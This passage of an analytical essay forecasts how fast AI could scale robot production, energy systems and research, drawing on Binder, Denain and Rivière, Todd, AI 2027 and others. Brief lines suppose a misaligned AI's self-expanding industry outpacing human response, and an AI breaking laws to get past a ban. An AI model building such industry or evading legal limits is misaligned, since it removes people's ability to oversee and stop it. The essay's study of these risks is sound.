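The first delay is in building factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

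Building enough factories would be easier. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The floor space estimate is optimistic, because it relies on the production target for a robot factory run by the American company Agility, which now makes at most a twentieth of that target. But it isn't absurd, since it implies about as many humanoids per square foot as car factories make cars. So few workers would be needed that a labor shortage would hardly slow the growth to 10 million robots a year, and robots that build robots would make little difference until later.

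Parts are a tighter constraint, particularly precision reducers. These are gearboxes that turn the fast, weak spin of an electric motor into the slow, strong movement of a limb. In the design that Denain and Rivière examine, a humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal ones for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. If all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for 500,000 robots, about 30 times as many as were made in 2025.

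Manufacturers can make more reducers, which need micrometre precision but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase production ten- to thirtyfold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot and lower that range, but much warehouse and factory work doesn't require such hands.

Much of 2028 would be spent building factories and expanding the supply of parts. Denain and Rivière conclude that production of humanoid robots could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

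These figures roughly agree with Binder's. If production doubled every year and reached 5 to 10 million robots a year after three years, manufacturers would have made about 14 to 29 million robots by the end of the fourth year. But the robots would also need equipment to work with, and the steelworks and smelters they staffed would use far more electricity than the robots themselves. A billion robots drawing 0.3 kilowatts each would use less than a tenth of the electricity that the world generates today.

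### People working for AI

AI can start reorganising physical work without robots. Davidson and Hadshar's research note for Forethought describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers. Workers could wear phones whose cameras and microphones let AI follow each task and suggest the next step. AI could also coordinate thousands of people on one project and revise the plan whenever something went wrong. This stage needs only better software, so it could begin while robot factories were still being built.

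Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. They assume that workers become twice as productive, organisations become three times as productive, and the number of people doing manual work doubles as AI takes over office jobs. As evidence, they cite studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the best firms produce about three times the average.

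A tenfold increase in physical output in the first years seems unlikely. The best firms are better partly because they employ the best workers and own better machines, so multiplying the gains together counts some of them twice. Doubling the number of workers in a steelworks also wouldn't double its output, because it would still have the same number of furnaces. Physical output can't rise tenfold until electricity and steel production rise a great deal, and in Binder's model electricity takes years to double.

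Better management could still speed up the build-out considerably. Construction sites lose time to late deliveries and mistakes, and a planner that tracked where everything was could avoid many of them. That would make Binder's shorter construction lags achievable much earlier.

### A billion robots a year

Growth is far faster in other forecasts. The table shows how much production would have to grow each year to match them, starting from the 200,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière project for the end of 2027.

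| Forecast | Robots a year | Time allowed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | 5–10 million | 3 years | 3- to 4-fold |
| Todd | 1 billion | 5 years | 5.5-fold |
| AI 2027 | 12 million | 1 year after superintelligence | 60-fold |
| A reader of Todd's post | 1 billion | about 1 year after superintelligence | 5,000-fold |

Todd reaches a billion robots a year by assuming that car factories switch to making robots, as they switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 135 billion kilograms in total. If half of that capacity by weight went into 80-kilogram robots, factories could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

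Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. By Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures, all the world's car factories together could make only about 80 million humanoids a year. A billion humanoids would also need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Reducer production would have to grow 4.6-fold every year for five years. Synthetic rubber production grew at that pace in wartime, but for less time. One of Todd's readers similarly objected that cars are simple to assemble, while robots have many precise joints that need careful testing, and expected the expansion to take 20 years.

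Todd says the estimate is only an order of magnitude and warns that a shortage of some part might limit production. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled annually, though Todd expects superintelligence to make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones. With human managers and today's parts, reaching tens of millions of robots a year within five years seems plausible, but reaching a billion does not.

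Another of Todd's readers expects a superintelligence to be making a billion robots a year within about a year. In this account, it studies the records of the leading car and robot companies and takes a week to plan how to convert existing factories. Six months later, the factories are making a million robots a year. The reader argues that much of what looks like a physical limit may be poor management, because SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, although both face the same physical obstacles.

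That is a good reason to expect superintelligence to beat Denain and Rivière's timetable, but it isn't enough to reach a billion robots in a year. The conversion alone would take half the year. Production would then have to grow a thousandfold in the other half, with suppliers of reducers, motors and batteries expanding almost as fast. With current engineering, this is the least plausible of the four forecasts. It would require a radically faster way of making things, such as the tiny self-copying machines the reader mentions as a possibility.

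AI 2027, a fictional but detailed forecast by Kokotajlo and others, falls in between. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and during 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. High salaries attract people who have lost their jobs, and AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, but it doubles faster because it can buy what it lacks from the human economy.

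In a note, AI 2027 has factories converting about five times faster than in the Second World War. In another, it defends the one-year doubling time by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, and AI 2027 estimates from the weight of the Empire State Building that the factory weighs well under a million tons. Binder's calculation is much better evidence for a similar figure, because it includes the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

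The million robots a month in AI 2027 are at the edge of what seems possible. If all of them were humanoids like today's, they would require 24 times the world's current output of reducers. Manufacturers would have to reach that level within a year, and converting a factory takes six to ten months. But AI 2027 describes "a variety of robots" designed by superintelligence, and simpler machines are much easier to make in bulk. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners. Wartime drone makers started out in small workshops and passed 2 million drones a year.

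The forecasts differ most over whether anyone can do without today's supply of precision parts and how much faster than people AI could run the work. All four also assume that robots are good enough to create the demand.

Some sceptics expect a much slower start. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, because companies need time to build factories and win approval. Waymo's driverless taxis already work, for example, but will take years to replace most human drivers. An estimate of 10 to 20 years seems too slow for 100 million robots if demand is as strong as Todd expects. At Denain and Rivière's plausible rate, followed by annual doublings, the total would reach 100 million six or seven years after the surge in demand began. Ten years is a reasonable estimate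 for a billion.

### Slow adoption and the pressure to compete

Waymo's slow expansion points to a broader objection. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but the new drugs will then wait years for clinical trials. They want institutions to find ways to shorten such delays, so they don't regard the delays as permanent.

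Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects the biggest effects to take decades, because many things have to go right before a capable AI changes the economy.

People would have many opportunities to slow a robot build-out, because somebody has to approve the mines, power lines and factories. Todd expects some institutions to require that robots perform better than people before allowing them to work, as they do with self-driving cars. He also thinks a public backlash could keep robots out of many jobs. Rising prices for physical goods would make a backlash more likely.

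*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome most of the obstacles that sceptics list. That may be true of obstacles that come from a lack of skill, such as badly run construction projects, but an AI facing a legal ban would have to either break the law or persuade people to change it.

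Binder replies that an AGI worker would fit into a company much as a skilled new employee does, so it should spread faster than cars or trains, which needed roads and tracks. Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

A difference of a few years greatly affects whether people can control an industrial explosion, even though it hardly matters for predicting when one will happen, because five extra years would roughly double the time people have during Binder's first doubling.

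Binder doubts that competing countries would hold back permanently. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. But a country that refused to join a ban would need an industrial base to expand from. Suppose it had 1% of the world's output and invested 13% of that in a self-copying sector. The formula for the first doubling, with *g* at 0.6, gives 12 years for that country to match today's world economy, compared with 4.5 years if every country invested the same share.

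China, by contrast, makes nearly all the world's humanoids, and a country that produced a sixth of world output and invested 40% of its own output, roughly as China does, would take only five and a half years. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots, citing national security and cybersecurity, An ninh Thủ đô reports. Such a ban might slow the spread of robots in America, but it also gives American companies a reason to build their own. To gain much time, an agreement would have to include the few countries that already have large heavy industries, but it could leave out most others for several years.

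## How far energy and materials would let growth speed up

The growth rates so far are for an automated economy that keeps making things the way American industry did in 2017. Binder expects production methods to change long before minerals run short, because AI workers would soon outnumber people and would find better ones. Even without new science, engineers could redesign factories around machines and bring laboratory technologies, such as ultra-thin solar cells, into mass production. How much faster the economy could then grow depends heavily on the energy needed to build an energy supply.

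### Factories without people

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes from the input-output tables whatever companies own or buy only for their staff. Offices and shops disappear entirely, and factories and vehicles become 10% cheaper because they no longer need bathrooms, car parks or dashboards. With plants running on emergency shifts and construction as fast as anyone has demonstrated, this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. The doubling time falls from about a year to nine and a half months. (The 0.68 is higher than the earlier figure of 0.59 because it leaves out costlier mining and fuel and assumes slightly shorter delays.)

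Binder is less confident about three other changes. Plants near the top of their industry get about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and AI managers might close a third of that gap. Factories could also use more labour and less machinery, since robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage. Finally, equipment could be cheaper and less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, total output grows a billionfold over 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long would contribute a tiny share of output for nearly all of its life.

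Together, the four changes give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year. The upper figure depends on how much engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of equipment. For those reductions, Binder relies on estimates by Anthropic's Claude that are not based on measurements.

Older production methods would also speed up growth. American industry spent seventy years replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of machinery needed per unit of output. With free labour, the 1947 economy could have copied itself more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy. Binder therefore had a computer choose the cheapest method for each of 97 goods, using tables from five different years between 1947 and 2017. If it mixes methods only for the goods that are easiest to compare, such as those measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, the growth rate is 1.12 a year with human-only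 costs removed. Mixing methods for all 97 goods, with better management and less durable equipment, gives 1.69 to 1.84. Binder's overall estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

An engineer who commented on the same part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thinks small machines would help even more. Most industrial processes run about five times faster in machines a fifth of the size, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The engineer calculated that an economy of miniature machines could double in about five weeks and later build full-sized goods. But it would still need electricity, and it couldn't keep doubling every five weeks if its solar panels took a year to return the energy used to make them.

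### Energy payback time

The energy payback time, *T*, is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy needed to build it. Suppose a solar panel takes 200 kilowatt-hours to make and produces 2 kilowatt-hours a day, so that *T* is 100 days. A hundred of these panels produce enough energy each day to make one more. Even if they power nothing else, and everything except energy is free, their number can't grow faster than 1% a day. In general:

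*g* ≤ 1/*T*

The doubling time is therefore at least 0.69*T*, or 69 days for these panels.

The same reasoning works for any industry that uses its own product. Steelworks need steel, for example, and machine tools are used to make machine tools. Binder calculated how long the equipment in each industry must run to reproduce itself, including what its suppliers need. The table compares today's energy mix with an all-electric economy running on today's solar panels. Both leave out human-only costs.

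| | Today's energy | All-electric, today's solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Payback: oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback: electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback: machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback: iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Payback: computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

The whole economy grows more slowly than any single industry's payback time would allow, because each industry also has to supply the others. With today's energy sources, the economy could double in about seven months, ignoring construction delays. On solar power, doubling would take 17 months, and the power industry alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year. A solar-powered economy would therefore gain little from faster steelworks until it had better solar panels.

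### The least energy a kilogram can take

An energy system's energy payback time depends on how much material it contains and how much energy each kilogram takes to make. The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy per kilogram. Aluminium in ore is bonded to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least 29 megajoules (about 8 kilowatt-hours) per kilogram of aluminium. The minimum for steel is about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram.

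The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of effort have barely improved on that. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, and that equipment takes energy to build.

For other materials, the theoretical minimum is a poor guide to how much energy production actually uses. Copper ore contains sulphur, which releases so much energy when it oxidises that extracting the copper could in theory need no outside energy, but miners have to use energy to dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Titanium production uses far more energy than the minimum, but every attempt to replace the standard process has failed.

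Much shorter payback times would therefore have to come mainly from using less material.

### Solar panels that last a year

Binder designed a solar power system to see how short the payback time could get. Fossil fuels could also have a short payback time, but they are finite and would damage the climate. Nuclear power stations are large and slow to build, and wind and hydropower can't expand enough.

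Today's solar panels contain a lot of glass and metal so that they can survive outdoors for 25 years. If the energy supply doubled every month, equipment more than a year old would be about a four-thousandth of the total, so building it to last longer than a year would waste material. Binder designs everything to last one year. Replacing it all annually would be feasible, because a system that takes ten days to generate the energy used to build it needs less than 3% of its lifetime output to build its replacement.

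The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including staples, compared with more than 10 kilograms for an ordinary panel. Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, produce the electricity. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Most of the energy needed to make the panel goes into the plastic and the barriers that keep water out.

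A square metre of solar collector takes 4.08 megajoules to make. At a sunny site, it delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it takes about 28 hours to produce the energy used to make it.

Cables and batteries add much more. The table shows the payback time of a system that stores energy overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres.

| Part of the system | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days |
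| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 6.6 days |
| Storage | 2.0 days |
| Total | 10.4 days |

The batteries turn iron ore, which costs almost nothing, into iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They lose about 45% of the energy, so the system needs a third more panels. Lithium-ion batteries lose only 10–15%, but they need about ten times as much processed material to store the same energy.

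Storage also saves metal in long transmission lines. Without it, a line must carry the midday peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as a line that carries a steady current. At 1,000 kilometres, leaving out the batteries lengthens the payback time to 12.3 days. When the factories are next to the panels, the payback time falls from 4.3 days to 1.7 without batteries. Distance has the largest effect, and sending the power 3,000 kilometres raises the payback time to 28 days even with storage.

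These figures are based on the energy needed today to produce each kilogram of material. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum, which isn't achievable in practice, the 10.4 days would fall to 3.4.

Nobody makes panels like these at scale. Binder assumes an efficiency of 25%, which is at the top of the range supported by the best laboratory cells of this type. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but using a simpler one would raise the losses only from 45% to 50%. Claude helped develop the design, and Binder warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. But the energy needed is spread over so many parts that a mistake about one is unlikely to change the total much. A payback time of around ten days looks credible if engineers can make the film survive outdoors for a year.

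### How delays and factories slow growth

An energy payback time of 10.4 days limits the growth rate to 1/10.4 per day, or 35 per year, which means doubling every 7.2 days. The true limit is lower, because the energy has to be used before the panels start working and because building the panel factories also takes energy.

Suppose the average unit of energy goes into the system *L* days before the system produces power. In an economy growing at a rate *g*, that energy could have grown by a factor of *e*^(*gL*) in the meantime, so the effective payback time is *Te*^(*gL*). The maximum growth rate then satisfies:

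*gTe*^(*gL*) = 1

Binder estimates that *L* could be 2.4 days if the factories were next to each other and nothing had to wait. Much of this delay comes from nightfall, since a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Refining copper takes a week, but the system contains too little copper for this to matter much. With *T* = 10.4 and *L* = 2.4, the solution is *g* = 0.0795 a day, or 29 a year, which gives a doubling time of 8.7 days.

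Better technology speeds up growth less when delays are longer. Halving the payback time doubles the growth rate if there is no delay, but with a ten-day delay, cutting the payback time from 10.4 to 5.2 days raises the growth rate by only about half.

The energy used to build factories matters because the factories would all be new. An aluminium smelting pot takes about 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules. The pot has to run for 16 days before making its aluminium has taken as much energy as building the pot did. Over a working life of a year or more, building the pot adds little to the energy needed per kilogram of aluminium. But if industry grows 5% a day, the average pot is only 20 days old, and building it adds nearly 80% to the energy needed per kilogram.

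Binder made the same calculation for all 36 processes needed to build the system. In total, the factories raise the payback time from 10.4 days to 10.4 + 154*g* days, where *g* is growth per day. Growth can't exceed 1 divided by this, so the maximum satisfies:

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1

The solution is *g* = 0.0536 a day, or about 20 a year, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Aluminium smelters account for 30% of the 154, and the factories that make transmission towers for another 19%.

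With delays and factories both included, the maximum growth rate is 16 a year, or one doubling every 16 days. This allows for the time to build the factories, which Binder expects to be two or three weeks for most of them and up to five weeks for aluminium smelters and porcelain kilns, whose linings crack if they heat up too quickly.

The factory figures are less certain than the panel figures, because Claude estimated the lightest plant that could do each job. Binder checked them against American industry and found that most existing plants contain one to six times as much energy for the same throughput. Trucking contains 19 times as much, mainly because trucks are often idle. If the new industry used factories like today's, its doubling time before delays would be 32 days instead of 13, so even a large error in Claude's estimates would still leave energy doubling in about a month.

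The table compares four designs, with both delays and factories included.

| Design | Payback time of the system alone | Maximum growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories beside the panels, no storage | 1.7 days | 27 | 9.2 days |
| Factories beside the panels, with storage | 4.3 days | 25 | 10 days |
| 1,000 km of transmission, no storage | 12.3 days | 11 | 23 days |
| 1,000 km of transmission, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 | 16 days |

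The payback times differ sevenfold, but the doubling times differ only 2.5-fold, because when the payback time is very short, factories and delays limit growth instead. Materials would also have to travel from one factory to the next, but if each trip took up to twelve days, including loading and waiting, the doubling time would still be between about ten days and a month for all four designs.

### Which elements run short

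A system this light could still use up some rare elements. The table compares what it would need with known reserves, in millions of tonnes. The last column shows how large the system could get before it exhausted the reserves. For comparison, the world now uses about 18 terawatts of power.

| Element | Needed for 18 terawatts | Reserves | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | under 0.19 | 60 terawatts |
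| Iodine | 1.6 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 6 | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 140 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 15.9 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |
| Iron | 495 | 87,000 | 3,200 terawatts |

Caesium, which the design uses in its perovskite, would run out first. Americans use no more than a few tonnes of caesium chemicals a year, according to *Cesium* (Tuck, 2026), a United States Geological Survey (USGS) summary. Replacing the world's present energy supply would take 60,000 tonnes of caesium. Rubidium can often replace caesium, but it is no easier to get. Binder thinks that engineers could design a perovskite without caesium and that iodine could come from seawater at a higher cost.

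Reserves are only part of what the Earth contains. They are a working inventory whose size depends on drilling costs, prices and demand (USGS, 2026). Companies look for more reserves when they need them.

The speed of mining would become a problem long before reserves ran out. *Iodine* (USGS, 2026) reports that a leading Chilean producer plans to add capacity for 4,000 tonnes of iodine a year. That new capacity would take 400 years to supply enough iodine for 18 terawatts of solar power. *Tin* (Friedline, 2026) reports that the world mines about 290,000 tonnes of tin a year. The same 18 terawatts would need only nine months of that output, but adding them in 16 days would require mining tin 17 times as fast as today.

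Copper reserves would run out once solar panels supplied 1,100 terawatts, and the larger amount in known deposits would run out at 1,700. Even at 1,700 terawatts, panels would cover less than a third of the world's land. These figures contradict Binder's claim that copper would become a constraint only after panels covered most of the land and supplied about 6,000 terawatts. Even 1,100 terawatts is about 60 times what the world uses now, but an energy supply that doubled every 16 days would grow that much in three months. The fastest growth that energy allows therefore could not last long without substitutes for copper.

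### What could be slower than energy

The 16-day figure is a limit on how fast one industry could grow after what might be decades of engineering progress, not a forecast for the economy. If energy were free but every other industry kept today's equipment, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and the economy would still take five and a half months to double. For the economy to grow at 16 a year, the rest of industry would also have to become about ten times faster.

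Binder thinks mines and smelters could keep up. Vehicles, robots and computer chips are harder to judge because they have long supply chains and contain many precise parts. The least material a chip factory needs is harder to work out than the thickness of a plastic film. Even a factory for the fairly simple silicon switches in the solar power system's converters would have to run for 151 days to process as much energy as it took to build, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelter.

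Advanced chips also take about 90 days to pass through a factory. An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow 49-fold in that time, so if chips took 1% of its resources at first, the delay would raise their effective share to 49%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that AI could cut most production times to a third. With a 30-day process, the economy would grow less than fourfold during production, and the effective share would be about 4%. Whether chips hold back the whole economy could therefore depend on whether AI can speed up the hundreds of steps in making them or make do with simpler ones.

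Past growth gives little support for a 16-day doubling time in complicated machines. None of the wartime build-ups that Denain and Rivière examined doubled output in less than five months. They found that production of robotic arms was doubling only every eight years, though weak demand explains much of that. Some algae double in a couple of hours, so physics doesn't rule out much faster copying, but industry also has to make chips and carry electricity across a continent.

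How well people could respond to a misaligned AI's industry may therefore depend on the industry's most complicated parts. If its machinery limited the industry to doubling every five and a half months, then no matter how good its solar panels were, it would not quite double in the time the EU took to prepare its investigation.

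## Inventing faster machines: research time and nanotechnology

An industry that doubled every 16 days would need technology that doesn't exist yet, such as a solar film that survives a year outdoors and much faster chip factories. Human engineers might need decades to develop it. AI could do the thinking much faster, but it would still have to test its ideas.

### Returns to research effort

Faster thinking should help soonest in AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI gets better at improving AI, but the remaining improvements also get harder to find. The *returns to research effort*, written *r*, measure which effect is stronger. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, continues at a steady rate when *r* is exactly 1, and slows down when *r* is below 1. It accelerates above 1 because research capacity grows faster than the problems get harder.

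Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, *λ* is how strongly extra labour speeds up research, and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With full automation, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because better software does more research on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so it rises over time if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1.

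Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill, who examined past progress in three subfields of AI. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent trends suggest, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as today.

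The 17 months begin only when AI does all the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The calculation also assumes that *r* stays the same and that nothing else slows progress.

The evidence for *r* is limited. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval includes values below 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.4 to 2.7. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from having more chips. But the data leave out most of the improvements developers make after a model's initial training, so *r* could be higher.

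An average *λ* of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work. For that reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) takes *λ* to be at most 1. A lower *λ* doesn't necessarily rule out an acceleration, because only the ratio of *λ* to *β* can be inferred from steady past growth. If *λ* is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

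Under the original calculation, software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months, so the calculation must fail before then. Ord, a philosopher, shows that growth can't behave like this unless the *generation time*, the time taken by one trip round the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. The ninth doubling in the calculation takes about two weeks, so at that pace a three-month training run would have to deliver six doublings, a 64-fold improvement. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much improvement that allows. Ord warns that if progress comes in larger jumps instead, society will lose the chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability.

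Experiments on AI software also use computing power. If bigger models need proportionally bigger experiments, software progress probably can't accelerate without more chips. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

Even without any acceleration, AI could supply a lot of research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million top researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. Some of that labour could go into solar films and chip factories.

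### Waiting for experiments

Suppose a project takes people ten years, and a fifth of that time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry. Unlimited thinking would remove the other eight years and leave two. More generally, if such experiments take a share *f* of the time and everything else becomes *s* times as fast, the project takes this many years:

10 × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

| Share of time taken by experiments | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Unlimited thinking |
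|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 1.5 years | 7 months | 6 months |
| 1% | 1.1 years | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

In the classic fast takeoff, superhuman AI makes centuries of technological progress within a year. By this arithmetic, even one century of progress in a year is possible only if experiments take up no more than 1% of research time.

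In most sciences the share is larger. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AI agents as making ideas abundant and easy to produce, while testing remains slow and expensive. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, led a team that spent nearly ten years working out how certain superbugs pass on antibiotic resistance. Before the team published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's research agent. Within two days, it produced five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. Having that explanation at the start would have saved the team years, but somebody would still have had to do the laboratory work to show that it was right and the other four were not.

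Economists analysed 207,000 research sessions for Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), they estimate that AI could raise scientific output up to sixteenfold, and that present technology could roughly double it in computational fields. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. A sixteenfold increase would be a very large change for science, but it is far below a hundredfold. If the limit comes from work that AI can't speed up, that work needs to be only about 6% of the total to cap the increase at sixteenfold.

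We can learn little about that limit from how scientists use AI now. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Almost all the scientists they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. But Liao and colleagues note that faster reading and writing may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks stay slow.

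AI can reduce the time spent on experiments by choosing them better. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and he picked two candidates while the AI system Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are far too few to measure an AI's judgement. But if AI doubled the share of experiments that succeed, researchers would need about half as many experiments to get the same number of successes.

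Laboratories can also run many experiments at once. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* describes how BigHat Biosciences used AI and automated equipment to make and test about 1,010 variants of two antibody fragments in ten weeks. The best variant of one fragment bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original.

Running trials in parallel helps only if it reduces the number of rounds. Suppose an invention takes 20 rounds of testing at five weeks each, or nearly two years. Testing a thousand variants per round instead of ten might cut that to five rounds, or about six months. But if each round lasts five weeks because cells need that long to grow, adding more robots won't make a round shorter.

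Simulation can remove the wait entirely when it is accurate enough. Mathematicians and computer scientists can often check an idea on a computer, which is one reason AI has progressed so quickly in those fields. Simulating how a plastic film decays over a year outdoors is harder, because small flaws and impurities affect the result. Engineers can age the film faster with heat and strong light, but they then need to check that real weather does the same damage.

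These delays are short by historical standards, but in an industrial explosion, an economy that doubles every 1.2 years would more than triple during two years of testing. The first few doublings would therefore rely mostly on existing technology, unless AI had a head start on the research.

### How hard is a particular invention?

Forecasts of rapid invention rarely include this kind of calculation. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will develop new technology radically faster than people could. Cotra thinks that after a year or two they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

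Epoch AI considers it plausible that automated AI research would soon leave human experts far behind. But Cotra's prediction also requires a shortage of brilliant workers to be the main thing holding these technologies back. Hardly anyone has checked that by working out how difficult a particular technology would be to develop. Epoch AI proposes to do so in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define exactly what it must do.
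2. State what AI is available, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Binder's solar power system. Binder defines the technology precisely and assumes plenty of robot labour, but mostly calculates how fast the finished system could multiply rather than how long AI would take to develop it. The third step would be to list the experiments needed. If the film needed six rounds of accelerated ageing at two months each and then a full year outdoors, for example, testing would take two years however clever the designers were. They could start building before the last test ended, but they would risk covering a desert with film that didn't last.

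In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and a rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI cites this as evidence that engineers can learn a lot about technologies that don't exist yet. It is better evidence that engineers can show a technology is possible than that they can predict how long it will take, because the 41-year gap couldn't have been calculated from the rocket equation. Epoch AI accepts that the method is mainly useful for finding a plausible path.

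Superintelligence might also find a method that no human forecaster would think of. Epoch AI suggests first considering a billion AI workers who are each as good as the top human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they needed thirty years, a superintelligence might still find a shortcut. It would help to know how the experts spent those years, because a superintelligence could shorten a period of confusion much more easily than a wait for materials to age.

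### Robots need little new science

Some technologies that matter for an industrial explosion may need very little invention. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks whether AGI would know what machines to build in place of human workers. Binder considers an economy that makes only what it needs to expand, so it has no use for waiters, lawyers or babysitters. Binder breaks the remaining jobs down into tasks and weights each task by the number of people who do it.

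More than half of the work is either unnecessary in an automated economy or something a remote worker could do, such as record-keeping and scheduling. Another 6% is operating vehicles, cranes and similar machines, and 8% is inspecting and measuring. Only 33% needs a body that can move about and handle objects. Factories account for half of that physical work, outdoor jobs for about a third, and maintenance and repair for the remaining 18%.

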